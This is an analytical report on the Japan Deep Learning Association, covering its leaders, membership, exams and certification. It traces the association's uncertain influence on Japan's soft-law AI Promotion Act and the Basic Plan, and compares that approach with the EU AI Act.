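# The Japan Deep Learning Association in Japanese AI governance: influence and criticism

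## The association, its leaders and its members

The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) is a non-profit body of companies and experts that promotes the use of deep learning in Japanese industry. Deep learning is the kind of artificial intelligence in which large neural networks learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. It is used in image recognition, machine translation and today's chatbots. The association dates from 1 June 2017, has its office in Tokyo's Marunouchi business district, and has roughly a hundred corporate members. Its chairman, Yutaka Matsuo, is an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo who also chairs the Japanese government's main expert panels on AI. The association comes up in discussions of how Japan governs AI in large part because he holds both positions.

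### Aims and working methods

By JDLA's own account, start-ups and other companies working with deep learning held talks for a year before they set up the association. Matsuo explains their aims in his message as chairman. He writes that from about 2012 deep learning had made machines much better at recognising images and sounds, which suited a manufacturing country with a shrinking population, and that other countries were adopting the technology quickly. Japan was short of engineers who could build such systems and of business people who knew the technology's limits. He therefore calls running exams the association's "first and most important activity". He adds that wide use of AI will require debate about law, privacy and ethics, and that the association can bring the state and companies together for that debate.

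JDLA sorts its work into five activities:

- promoting use, through conferences, collections of case studies, and working groups on technical and legal problems;
- advising society, which in practice means supplying information to administrators and lawmakers;
- training both engineers and "generalists", people who apply deep learning in a business without building it;
- international work on ethical, legal and social questions;
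- public understanding, aimed at people who expect too much of AI as well as people who fear it.

Much of JDLA's joint work with members happens in study groups. The board chooses each theme and appoints a chair, usually one of its own directors. According to JDLA's guide to the groups, *研究会のご案内* (2020), the chair and vice-chairs then narrow the topic and pick speakers, and the group meets eight to ten times a year, each time for a 20-minute talk, 20 minutes of discussion and an hour of socialising. Under the same guide, the chair submits an interim report and then a final one to the board, and the secretariat publishes the final one once the board has approved it. A later guide, JDLA (2023), lets any member company send observers and the chair invite ministries and agencies. One of the groups it covers dealt with AI governance and was led by Arisa Ema, an associate professor at the University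 of Tokyo and a JDLA director.

The association also produces a standard contract for deep learning projects, which is meant to make deals between start-ups and large companies easier and is written mainly for the start-up doing the work. It offers a free template from which companies and local governments can draft their own rules on generative AI. In 2026 the JDLA added the AI Governance Core Certification (C certification), which certifies how an organisation manages its use of AI. Matsuo presented it in a sponsored interview, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*.

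### The board

JDLA lists fourteen people on its board, including Matsuo. Five of them hold senior posts at technology companies. Takeshi Izaki is a senior director at the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Tadao Nagasaki is president of OpenAI Japan, part of the company that makes ChatGPT. Yousuke Okada is chief executive of ABEJA, a Japanese AI company that sells its own language models. Satoshi Yagi is an executive at the software company Fujisoft, and Takashi Takekawa founded and runs the company zero to one, which sells online training.

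University researchers form a group of about the same size. They include Matsuo, Ema, Naoaki Okazaki of the Institute of Science Tokyo, and Hironobu Fujiyoshi and Takayoshi Yamashita of Chubu University. Keita Nishiyama is also listed as a project professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, but had a long earlier career in government. Nishiyama headed the Commerce and Information Policy Bureau at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs Japan's industrial policy, before leaving in 2020.

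The remaining directors are Taichi Kakinuma, a lawyer; Mitsunori Nanno, the former chief executive of FiNC Technologies; and Ryutaro Okada, the association's executive director and full-time organiser. Okada co-founded ABEJA in 2012, so two of the fourteen directors have a tie to that company. The board also has four special advisers, including Akio Mimura, honorary chairman of Nippon Steel, and Hiroshi Komiyama, a former president of the University of Tokyo.

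### Who belongs

The JDLA has four classes of member. Regular members are companies whose core business involves deep learning. Supporting members are corporations that agree with the association's activities, and they join at platinum, gold or silver level. Expert members are individuals, and municipal members are local governments and boards of education. Only regular members and supporting members at gold level or above can nominate vice-chairs for the study groups.

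The association had 46 regular members, 49 supporting members and 25 municipal members in July 2024, according to the latest full count, which Ryutaro Okada gave in a talk on training people for the AI era, *AI時代に求められる人材育成* (Okada, 2024). Nine of the regular members had gone public since joining. Membership was up from 30 regular and 28 supporting members in Izaki's 2020 slides, which the economic research institute RIETI hosts. The municipal members include prefectures such as Niigata and Shiga, large cities such as Nagoya and Sapporo, and small cities such as Mitoyo in Kagawa.

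The association shows its member companies as logos, without a written list of names, so a company's own announcement is the most reliable evidence of its membership. The operator of harBest, a service that pays crowd workers to label AI training data, announced in *日本ディープラーニング協会(JDLA)に正会員企業として入会* that it became a regular member on 27 January 2025.

JDLA's *Association Member* lists twenty expert members by name, most of them academics. Several work in industry, including Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, Shixiang Shane Gu of Google DeepMind and Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. Some of the job titles are out of date (Matsuo is still listed as a project associate professor, a rank he left in 2019), so the affiliations may be outdated too.

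### The exams

The JDLA runs two main exams. The G test, for generalists, covers the basics of AI methods and their business use. The E certificate, for engineers, tests the theory needed to build deep learning systems. The fees and formats below are as of November 2026 and come from two pages on a website that tracks exam dates, oaoage's *G検定 2027年1月の試験日と申込み期間（1/8まで）・合格率* and *E資格 2027年2月の試験日と申込み期間（12/1〜）・合格率*. The totals come from Okada's slides.

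| | G test | E certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fee, with tax | 13,200 yen | 33,000 yen |
| Student fee | 5,500 yen | 22,000 yen |
| Format | About 145 questions, online or at a test centre | About 100 questions, at a test centre |
| Candidates up to July 2024 | 121,123 | 10,915 |
| Passes up to July 2024 | 80,087 | 7,885 |

Employees of JDLA member companies pay 27,500 yen for the E certificate. At its February 2026 sitting 1,317 people took it and 911 passed.

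The G test began with 1,448 candidates in 2017 and took about six years to exceed 110,000 in total. A rival test, the Generative AI Passport, run by the Generative AI Utilization and Promotion Association (GUGA), reached the same total in two years and eight months. Its June 2026 sitting alone drew 21,752 people, according to クラウド Watch's *GUGAの「生成AIパスポート試験」、2026年6月試験で累計受験者数が11万名を突破* (2026). The JDLA has discontinued its own short generative AI test.

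JDLA's income includes exam fees and membership dues, but its public profile gives no income figures, so the share that comes from exams is unclear. Okada's yearly totals allow a rough estimate of the exam fees. They imply about 23,400 G candidates and 2,200 E candidates in 2023. At the prices in the table, those candidates would have paid around 176 million yen if all were students and around 380 million yen if none were. The true sum is probably between the two, though discounts for groups or repeat candidates could lower it.

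#### Accredited courses and their sellers

Candidates for the E certificate must complete a JDLA-accredited course within the two years before the exam. Universities and private companies sell these courses and set their own prices, and the exam fee is separate. In slides hosted by the Cabinet Office, the association argued that a short exam alone is a poor measure of an engineer because training a deep learning model takes time and involves chance (JDLA, 2018). It also wanted more people to be able to teach the subject. Seven companies offered accredited courses at the time.

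At least one seller of such courses now sits on the board. Takekawa's company, zero to one, was offering an accredited E course by March 2022, when Takekawa presented it at a briefing on a METI scheme for retraining workers. Takekawa was not yet a director but already sat on the JDLA's human resource development committee, which prepares the exam questions. The company profile in *リスキル講座認定制度説明会* (Takekawa, 2022) also lists Matsuo as one of its four advisers. Another adviser, Takayuki Okatani of Tohoku University, is a JDLA expert member.

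METI certified the course as training in advanced digital skills from October 2020 to September 2026, and the ministry's course outline, *第四次産業革命スキル習得講座 講座情報*, records that it qualified for public training benefits. It is unclear whether ABEJA, Fujisoft or any other company with a director on the board also sells an accredited course.

### The Matsuo Lab and its start-ups

Matsuo's research group at the University of Tokyo, the Matsuo Lab (now formally the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab), is legally separate from the JDLA, but the two share people and material. For example, Okada's 2024 talk for the association reused slides from the lab, from Izaki at NVIDIA and from a METI official.

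The lab takes students from coursework into business. They start with an introductory data science course, then go on to advanced courses or to paid-for research projects with companies, where they work as interns. Some then found companies with the lab's help. According to *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (Matsuo, 2025), a presentation from April 2025, the courses had 27,122 students in fiscal 2024, up from 12,480 the year before and 139 in 2014, and the plan for fiscal 2025 was 70,000. The growth came partly from new courses, such as one on AI for managers that had about 7,000 students, and from opening courses to school pupils.

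Twenty-five joint research projects with companies were running at once in fiscal 2024. The partners Matsuo names include Panasonic, for an AI recreation of its founder, Konosuke Matsushita; TIER IV, for self-driving cars; and Nippon Television, for scheduling advertisements. Google became a partner in June 2024, with a plan to apply generative AI to local problems in all 47 prefectures by 2027.

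The pipeline had led to 35 Matsuo Lab start-ups. To use that name, a registered trademark, a company must have been founded by people from the lab or with the lab's support. The lab must also see potential for growth in both the company's technology and its business, and the company must share the lab's philosophy and help train the next generation. Two of the start-ups had listed on a stock exchange, and three had been through a merger or acquisition.

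No figure is available for how many of the 35 companies are also JDLA members. Such a figure would show how much of the association's membership comes from its chairman's own laboratory. The lab and the association both present their companies as logos, and neither counts the overlap.

### Matsuo's company and UN posts

Matsuo has been an outside director of SoftBank Group, the technology investor, since June 2019. SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2024) classes him as an independent officer and says the company nominated him for his knowledge of AI, though he has no management experience. He sits on the company's nominating and compensation committee, and the company credits him with speaking up for minority shareholders. SoftBank Group has close business ties with OpenAI. In February 2025 the two companies agreed to set up a joint venture, SB OpenAI Japan, to sell OpenAI's technology to Japanese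 companies.

Matsuo's University of Tokyo profile, *Yutaka Matsuo*, lists his other posts and the years they began. He became technical adviser to Matsuo Institute Inc. in 2020 and a director of the AI Robot Association in 2024. In 2025 he joined the board of Panasonic Holdings, again as an outside director. He has been a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert body under the United Nations, since 2026.

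## How far the association shapes government policy

JDLA directors have sat on all three expert bodies that advised the Japanese government on its AI law and now advise it on putting that law into practice. The association may therefore have helped steer Japan towards soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that carry no fines. But the ministries, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and big business may already have settled on that course, with the JDLA simply adding its support. The public record fits this second explanation better, but the minutes leave out so many speakers' names that a larger role for the association cannot be ruled out.

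### Seats on the three expert bodies

Matsuo has chaired three government expert bodies on AI. The first, the AI Strategy Council, became the government's main expert body in May 2023. It replaced an earlier council, and Matsuo chaired it from the start, according to *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), a news item from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). In July 2024 the government set up the second, the AI Institutional Study Group, under the Council to consider whether Japan needed an AI law and what kind. The AI Promotion Act followed in 2025, and the third body, the AI Strategy Expert Panel, now advises the government under that act.

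| Body | Members | JDLA directors | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Strategy Council (from 2023) | 8 | Matsuo, Arisa Ema | 25% |
| AI Institutional Study Group (from 2024) | 14 | Matsuo, Ryutaro Okada | 14% |
| AI Strategy Expert Panel (from 2025) | 16 | Matsuo, Arisa Ema, Yousuke Okada | 19% |

These counts come from the government's rosters for the Council, the Study Group and the Expert Panel. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, whom the JDLA lists as an expert member, was also on the Council and the Expert Panel. Including Kitano raises the totals to three of eight and four of sixteen. However, expert membership is a looser tie than a directorship, and it is unclear when Kitano joined the JDLA.

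JDLA's *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅱ期）第1回 開催報告* (2021) records that Ema was a JDLA director by September 2021, well before the Council existed. Yousuke Okada of ABEJA is on the board now, but it is unclear whether he had joined it when the government appointed him to the Expert Panel.

Ryutaro Okada, the JDLA's executive director, is the only one of these people whom the government listed under the JDLA's name. It listed the others under their universities or companies. Atsushi Okada, who was on the Council and is now on the Expert Panel, shares his surname but is a lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto and is not on the JDLA's board. Yuka Kakinuma, who represented an association of consumer advisers on the Study Group, is a different person from Taichi Kakinuma, the lawyer on the JDLA's board.

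Other industry groups also had seats on the Study Group. Koichiro Okamoto represented the Software Association of Japan, and Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC represented Keidanren, Japan's main big-business federation. The JDLA's formal representation was therefore no greater than theirs. Matsuo probably had more influence as chair than an ordinary member did, since he summed up discussions and put the final text to the members for approval. But Cabinet Office officials presented and revised the drafts. Similarly, in 2023 a team of ministry officials turned the Council members' views into policy.

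### From the first meeting to the AI Promotion Act

The Study Group first met on 2 August 2024, jointly with the Council. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, gave it four principles to work from:

- balance the response to risks with the promotion of innovation, using guidelines as the base and adding measures according to the size of the risk;
- keep the system flexible enough for rapid changes in technology and business;
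- make it compatible with international rules;
- have the government buy and use AI properly.

Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University, a member of the Study Group, quoted the principles in slides for its fifth meeting. Kishida said he was taking account of the views members had expressed that day, so those views may have affected the wording. But the preference for guidelines was in place before the group had heard from any outside witnesses.

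The hearings took up three meetings in August and September and had fifteen witnesses, including Google, Microsoft Japan, Meta, the city of Kobe, the delivery company Yamato Transport and several academics. ABEJA, a firm with ties to the JDLA's board, was also a witness, so it could present its views separately from the association.

The group did not meet again for more than three months. At 8:30 a.m. on 26 December, it had an hour to discuss a complete draft report, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). By 10:00 the members were at the prime minister's office for a half-hour joint meeting with the Council, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). Most of the drafting, and any lobbying over it, must have happened during the months between meetings, which the minutes do not cover.

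The public could comment from 27 December to 23 January. In its summary, the secretariat counted 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. Many individuals said that guidelines and existing laws were inadequate and that Japan needed rules with penalties. Some also complained that the panel and its witnesses should have included people whose work ends up in AI training data. Companies and associations were more concerned that investigations and certification would become too burdensome.

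The officials made additions to the text, but told the members on 4 February 2025 that the substance had not changed. Matsuo asked whether everyone accepted the revised text, and nobody objected. The meeting was scheduled for half an hour. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible, closed it by promising to aim for a bill in that session of parliament, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

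In the interim report that came out of this process, the Study Group recommended a law that would provide a legal basis for a national strategy and a central body to coordinate AI policy. The law would also let the government request information from companies, including foreign ones, and investigate serious incidents and give advice afterwards. Otherwise, the group relied on existing laws and voluntary action, and would add binding rules only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work.

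On 28 May 2025, parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which sets duties to cooperate but no penalties. According to 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), Kiuchi told the Council five days later that the government had based the bill on the interim report, and thanked Matsuo and others for their help with the bill's design and passage. Matsuo had also given evidence on the bill to the lower house. There is little doubt that the Study Group's work influenced the law, but the JDLA's contribution to the Study Group is much less clear.

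### What members with JDLA ties asked for

Ryutaro Okada attended at least five of the seven meetings: two of the hearings, according to 内閣府's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) and *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), and all three meetings on the draft. But the minutes of the discussions on the draft do not name the members who commented. Several comments on 26 December would suit an industry association. One member welcomed the attention to start-ups, another wanted any duties on companies to be clear and no wider than necessary, and a third thought that penalties at this first stage would leave people preoccupied with the details of their obligations. At the final meeting, someone supported the report on behalf of the business world. Okada could have made any of these comments, but the Software Association and Keidanren also had people in the room, and Keidanren seems the more likely source of a statement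 on behalf of business as a whole.

Matsuo's remarks as chair are attributed to him by name. On 4 February they were almost entirely about procedure, but on 2 June he told the Council that Japan had plenty of room to grow because it had been slow to adopt digital technology and AI. He suggested using AI in medicine, public administration and robotics, training more people at universities and technical colleges, and helping Asian and developing countries build AI skills. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, spoke next and asked for the government's forthcoming Basic Plan on AI to cover combining AI with robots. Officials may well have prepared Ishiba's remarks before the meeting, even though he appeared to be acting on Matsuo's suggestion.

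The best evidence of what individuals wanted comes from the Expert Panel. Its members met on 9 April 2026 to discuss revising the Basic Plan, which the cabinet had approved the previous December, and the minutes of that meeting attribute each opinion to a named member. The three JDLA directors asked for quite different things:

- Matsuo wanted the strategy to set out Japan's relations with other groups of countries, the action it expected from each part of Japanese society, and the policy tools available. As examples of tools, he gave laws, guidelines, qualifications, certification and subsidies.
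- Ema wanted investment targets that would reward companies for developing AI responsibly. She also asked for a forum on ethical and cultural questions, with philosophers and anthropologists working alongside engineers.
- Yousuke Okada wanted half of all companies, small ones included, to have AI firmly in use, which he expected to add between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points to real economic growth. He also suggested considering a legal requirement for safety systems run by AI, since people might not be able to keep up.

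There is little sign here of a common JDLA position. Okada's suggestion of a new legal requirement also differs from the soft-law approach usually associated with the JDLA's leaders. Matsuo mentioned qualifications and certification, both of which the JDLA provides, but he named no particular scheme. Naganuma, who was absent, asked more directly in written comments for the state to set out a framework of qualifications and skills to help companies train and place their staff.

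Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, ended the meeting by stressing the need for people who understand both AI and the industries using it, and for support for small companies. Okada had raised training and small companies, but so had members with no seat on the JDLA's board. Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, for example, had asked for people who could help small companies use AI in practice. Onoda's remarks therefore cannot be attributed to any one member.

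### The consensus before the Study Group

METI, the industry ministry, had reached a similar position four years earlier. In January 2021 an expert group it had convened, AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会, published an interim report, *我が国の AI ガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0* (2021), which advised against binding rules across all uses of AI for the time being. The group said companies were struggling to apply the broad AI principles that governments had already agreed, such as fairness and transparency. It argued that detailed legal duties would give companies clearer instructions, but would also fall behind the technology and discourage new products. It therefore recommended non-binding guidelines to help companies apply the principles, and left fields such as cars and medicine to their existing regulators. The Study Group of 2024 kept most of this arrangement and added a law to support the government's own role.

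JDLA figures also had some part in METI's work. The METI group's roster lists one member, Kawakami of the consulting firm IGPI, as a JDLA director as well. The group also cited a June 2020 paper by Takashi Matsumoto and Ema. They had pointed out that companies such as Google often control the data, the model and the final service, while in Japan these tend to belong to separate companies, which need a way to discuss risks with one another. The group used the paper to support its case against giving every business the same guidance. Matsumoto, of the accounting and consulting group Deloitte Tohmatsu, later served under Ema as vice-chair of the JDLA's study group on AI governance, according to JDLA's *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅲ期）第1回 開催報告* (2022). METI's use of the paper is the clearest case of a JDLA figure's ideas reaching a government text before the act. However, METI's experts cited it under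 its two authors' names alone, and the paper came out a month before the JDLA study group began.

METI also brought ideas to the association. On 18 February 2021, two METI officials, Hiroki Habuka and Hirofumi Sugano, spoke to the same JDLA study group, according to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #9* (2021). Sugano went through the January report. Habuka introduced a second METI report, on "agile governance", a day before the ministry published the draft. Under agile governance, companies and regulators repeatedly analyse risks, set goals, design and run a system, and then evaluate and improve it. Participants raised practical problems, such as the difficulty of persuading clients to pay attention to risk assessment. The officials probably learned something too, but they had already worked out their policy before the session.

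The Liberal Democratic Party's (LDP) *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) describes the AI Promotion Act as the result of a legal framework the party had proposed, and lists the creation of the AI Strategy Council among the achievements since the party's first AI white paper in 2023. A governing party has obvious reasons to take credit for a law, but the LDP's slogan does appear in the government's discussions. The party had been calling for "the world's most AI-friendly society" since 2023, and Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, told the Study Group's final meeting that the aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country had guided the talks and would not change. The LDP also had the votes and the ministers to turn a proposal into a bill, which no association has.

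Keidanren's involvement goes back further. Kitano was vice-chair of the government panel that drew up Japan's principles for human-centred AI in 2018. The minutes of its second meeting list him as head of a Keidanren task force and do not mention the JDLA. In a later government document on the choice between binding and non-binding rules, METI's experts cited Keidanren's 2019 warning that a uniform legal duty to explain AI decisions would hold back the use of AI. They also cited its 2020 objection to any European rule that would too readily make companies disclose their algorithms. No comparable record is available for the JDLA.

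The JDLA may still have helped to form the consensus. Its stated work includes informing officials and lawmakers, and private briefings would leave few traces in published minutes.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Anyone can trace the influence of some public comments on the interim report, from the request to a small edit in the published text. JEITA, the electronics industry association, asked the Study Group to mention AI's potential to aid scientific discovery and human creativity, and the final report includes a sentence on this. The AI Governance Association objected to an unclear phrase about laws "without regulation", and officials changed it to laws without penalties.

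Larger requests are harder to trace into policy, even when the submission is published. In *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025), the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation, asked for soft law as the basis with a minimum of binding law, and opposed penalties. Officials promised an amendment in reply to a group of comments that included the point about soft law, but did not specify what they would change. The draft already leaned toward soft law.

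Neither the JDLA nor Keidanren is among the 38 organisations that commented, which suggests that groups with a seat on the panel saw less need to write in. Their absence is therefore weak evidence about their influence. Study Group members could submit papers, as Kudo did, so a paper from Ryutaro Okada would be useful evidence, and the drafts that officials wrote between September and December 2024 would be more useful. If a provision was missing from one draft and present in the next, and the JDLA was the first to propose it, that would be strong evidence that the association had changed the text.

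The Basic Plan allows a similar test because the Expert Panel's minutes identify speakers by name. Yousuke Okada's target of half of all companies is specific enough to look for in the revised plan and in the officials' earlier papers. A match would suggest that Okada had influence. Crediting the JDLA too would require evidence that the association made the same request in its own name.

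## The case for adoption first and soft law, compared with the EU AI Act

Supporters of Japan's approach think the country's most pressing AI problem is that too few companies use AI, and they expect new binding rules to make this worse. Little of their published argument comes from the JDLA itself. Matsuo's sponsored interview on C certification can count as the association's view because he gave it as chairman, but he did not discuss regulation or the EU in it. Hiroki Habuka, one of the METI officials who addressed the JDLA's study group in 2021, makes the fullest case for soft law. He now writes as a non-resident fellow of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and does not speak for the JDLA.

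### Why supporters put adoption first

The government justified the AI Promotion Act partly by saying that Japan is behind in developing and using AI, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data protection think tank, cites a Stanford University index that ranked Japan twelfth in the world for private investment in AI. Matsuo made a similar point in the 日経ビジネス電子版 Special interview, saying that the United States and China lead both in building the most advanced models and in using AI, and that Japan's total effort seemed too small next to theirs. He advised companies simply to use AI, starting with easy tasks such as drafting documents.

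The shrinking workforce makes the lag in adoption more harmful. Only 8.9% of the health and care sector and 12.4% of logistics and transport use generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). Both sectors struggle to find workers. A care home that cannot fill its posts may provide less care without an AI tool, so waiting for perfect rules also does harm.

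However, low use does not show that regulation is the obstacle, since Japan fell behind while relying on guidelines. Matsuo said that companies often ask what they should do about AI governance, which suggests that uncertainty holds some of them back. The official outline of the act mentions that many citizens are worried about AI, and firm rules might reassure them. FPF says buyers may come to prefer AI that meets EU rules because they see it as more trustworthy.

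Supporters also argue that existing laws cover most of the harm AI causes. Habuka makes this case in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, arguing that AI mostly amplifies familiar risks and seldom creates new kinds. If he is right, laws on privacy, copyright and safety should apply whatever technology a company uses, and those laws do carry penalties.

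Some older rules also prevented companies from using AI. In a later CSIS report, *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, Habuka writes that by May 2025 the government had revised 7,983 of 8,162 rules that required people, for example, to inspect equipment by eye or be present on site. Companies may now use AI for this work. But the revised rules do not specify how well the AI must perform or who is liable if it fails, and Habuka expects companies to hesitate to adopt it until they know. J-AISI is working on ways to evaluate such systems, with healthcare and robotics as priorities.

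The last argument is that soft law is faster to change, because ministries can revise guidelines without going through parliament. They issued the AI Guidelines for Business in 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025. The EU has had more trouble keeping to its plans. In *AI 規正論 2.0*, Fumio Shimpo of Keio University describes delays to the technical standards that support the EU AI Act and an "omnibus" proposal to loosen the law.

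But speed only helps if officials notice a problem while they can still fix it. JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #1(PhaseⅡ)* (2021) records that Ema raised this difficulty at the AI governance study group in September 2021, when she described the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot easily predict a technology's effects before society uses it or control it once it is widespread. She thought that developers might partly escape the dilemma by adjusting AI as they go, if they consider its effects from the start. That condition is stricter than "use it first", and a guideline cannot force anyone to meet it.

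Habuka's support for soft law also has conditions. He writes that start-ups often lack the resources for safety and governance, so the government has to keep producing explanations of the law, methods for evaluating safety, and guidance on contracts. He also wants the government to replace closed discussions, such as those of the Study Group, with an open process that draws on many fields.

### The AI Promotion Act and the Basic Plan

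The AI Promotion Act came partly into force on 4 June 2025 and fully on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. It puts the AI Strategic Headquarters in charge of policy. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. It proposes an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approves. The act also requires the government to support research, data centres and education, and to write guidelines that follow international norms.

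The government can collect information about AI and investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance or advice. The official outline of the act says businesses "shall cooperate" with government measures, but Habuka and FPF both describe this duty as non-binding. The act sets no fine for companies that refuse.

Bad publicity might substitute for fines. FPF cites Japanese news reports that the government could probably name companies responsible for serious infringements, and thinks this could be a powerful deterrent in a business culture that values reputation highly. But the legal basis looks thin. The English outline lists "announcement" among the government's measures, while the Japanese version refers only to providing information.

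Habuka worries about the opposite effect, that honest companies will learn to keep quiet if disclosing problems attracts criticism and refusing to disclose them does not. He suggests restricting sensitive information to specific recipients. This would probably encourage companies to share more with the government, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether the government had acted on what it learned.

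#### The second Basic Plan

The government released a draft revision of the first Basic Plan about six months after the cabinet approved it. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government was responding to rapid technical progress and the growing risk of AI-aided cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced on 10 July 2026 that the headquarters had settled the draft of this second plan, according to her office.

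The second plan still focuses mainly on adoption. Takaichi promised public and private investment in robots and in AI built for particular industries, including fields where AI could ease labour shortages. But she also promised to review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, and to strengthen J-AISI. In October the government's expert panel took up plans for working groups whose tasks include discussing amendments to the act, 日本時事新聞 reported.

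The government's timetable also puts adoption first. On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked ministers for a picture of how Japan would use AI in 2030, principles for reform and an action plan for adoption, all by the end of the year. He told them to continue the review of the act but left detailed work on strengthening AI governance until after the new year, according to the prime minister's office. If the review produces a duty to submit advanced models for evaluation, Japan will have moved somewhat closer to the EU's approach.

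### A model developer and an employer under both systems

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones and much lighter requirements for the rest. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and are the basis of today's chatbots. Fines range from 7.5 million to 35 million euros, or 1% to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to FPF.

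These duties apply in stages. Those for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine these developers followed a year later. Most high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026. The Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 would postpone the duties for uses such as hiring to December 2027 at the latest. Whether an employer has to comply today depends on whether the EU adopted that proposal in time.

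#### The developer

A Japanese company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how it built and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk", the company must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against attack and report serious incidents.

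In Japan the same company has no equivalent duties under the AI Promotion Act. The AI Guidelines for Business recommend many similar practices, but the company can ignore them without breaking the law. Japanese copyright law generally lets the company train on other people's work unless this unfairly harms the copyright holder. The government can ask the company for information. Habuka suggests the government could use the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 agreement on AI governance, to examine advanced models.

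Japan came close to a stricter system in early 2024, when both the LDP and the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team proposed binding rules for large models. According to Habuka, the Study Group later rejected regulating only those models and wanted officials to judge actual risks rather than a model's size.

A developer that wants European customers must do the EU paperwork anyway, so Japan's lighter law mainly benefits companies that serve only Japan or other countries with light rules. These include many of the start-ups that adoption-first policy is meant to help.

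#### The employer

The EU AI Act treats AI tools that rank job applicants as high-risk. The supplier of such a tool must manage its risks, prepare technical documents and have a quality control system. An employer that uses the tool must assign someone to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. An employer that builds its own tool also has the supplier's duties. Regulators can act if a supplier or employer skips a required step, even if no applicant has been harmed.

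Employers in Japan have no AI-specific duties. Labour and privacy laws still apply, but Habuka explains that enforcement in Japan depends on whether a harmful outcome has occurred. He attributes the difference from Europe partly to culture. He says Europeans see AI strictly as a tool and are uneasy about letting it judge people, while the Japanese are more comfortable treating humans and AI as equals. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that many individuals asked the Study Group for rules with penalties.

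The two examples suggest that Japan's method works better for some harms than for others. When a delivery robot hits someone, the harm is obvious and existing law can be applied. A rejected applicant seldom knows how the software ranked them, and would need to compare many applications to find a bias. The EU's required steps make such problems easier to catch, but a small employer has to pay for those steps even if its tool is harmless.

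### What the JDLA offers where rules do not bind

The JDLA's study group proposed spreading responsibility among many organisations, an arrangement it called an "AI governance ecosystem" and developed in reports in 2021 and 2022. Ema again started from Japan's divided supply chains, in which no one company can manage all the risks or easily trace the cause of an accident.

JDLA's *Histories : The AI Governance Ecosystem* (2021) sets out the first version. Developers and service providers manage their own projects and staff. Auditors, certification bodies, insurers and accident investigators work with these companies, while consumer groups, educators and the media support users. The state makes laws and supplies data, and other bodies handle security, monitoring and whistleblowing.

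This usefully shows who could do what, but it does not oblige anyone to take part. Members of the study group said it was hard to see who should provide the incentives. Ema also acknowledged that some problems in Japan do not fit within existing law, auditing or insurance, and left open whether new laws were needed. She wanted each industry to lead in setting fair and safe practices while avoiding overregulation. Her view, published by the JDLA, comes close to supporting soft law, but it appears in a summary of her talk, and the board did not adopt it as policy.

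The template for generative AI rules, first issued in May 2023, is more practical. It helps an organisation tell staff what they may enter into AI tools and what to check before using the results. The JDLA released it months after ChatGPT had made such tools popular, much faster than parliament could have passed a law. But soft rules can go out of date too. A list of AI guidelines on the yostos website, which includes a government plan from December 2025, gives the JDLA's version 1.1, from October 2023. If version 1.1 is still the latest, the JDLA last revised the text before AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, became common at work.

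### How C certification works

The JDLA awards C certification to companies, local governments and other legal entities that meet four criteria:

- they know which AI they are using, including tools that individual departments have adopted on their own;
- they have a unit responsible for dealing with AI risks;
- they assess those risks;
- they respond to the risks they find.

According to Matsuo, an applicant first works with a JDLA member consultancy that has registered with the association. The consultancy looks at how the applicant uses AI and helps it write and implement internal rules. The applicant then applies to the JDLA, which reviews its arrangements and awards the certificate. Some consultancies may continue to support their clients afterwards.

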